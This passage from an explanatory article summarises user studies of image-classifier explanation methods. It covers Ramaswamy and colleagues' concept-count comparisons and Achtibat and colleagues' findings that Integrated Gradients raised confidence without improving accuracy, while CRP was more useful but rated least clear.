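| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the formula gave the right answer if someone ticked every concept correctly, so people's mistakes came from ticking concepts incorrectly. Concepts such as "sconce" or "ottoman" are easy to miss in a cluttered room. Although the explanations were more accurate than they would be in practice, they gave people almost no advantage over a set of example pictures, which took less time to use.

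Random guessing among four classes would be right 25 percent of the time, so both kinds of explanation may have helped. But the study had no group without explanations, and people can often guess a scene classifier's output by recognising the scene. The study also didn't include heatmaps.

When participants could choose the number of concepts in an explanation, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. A full CRP explanation can involve about a hundred channels, so keeping to the sizes most participants chose means leaving out most of the channels. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and the researchers expect a developer looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

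### Confidence and clarity

An explanation does harm if it makes people more confident without making them right more often. In Achtibat and colleagues' study, people who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77 percent, but did hardly better than guessing. People who saw CRP reported about 76 percent confidence, which was much closer to how often they were right. They were more confident than people who saw LRP, Grad-CAM or SHAP heatmaps, but they also gave more correct answers, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified.

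Participants nevertheless rated CRP the least clear, and Integrated Gradients and LRP the clearest. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the amount of information in CRP overwhelmed some people. A developer who chose a method by asking users which was clearest might well have picked Integrated Gradients, the least useful of the five.
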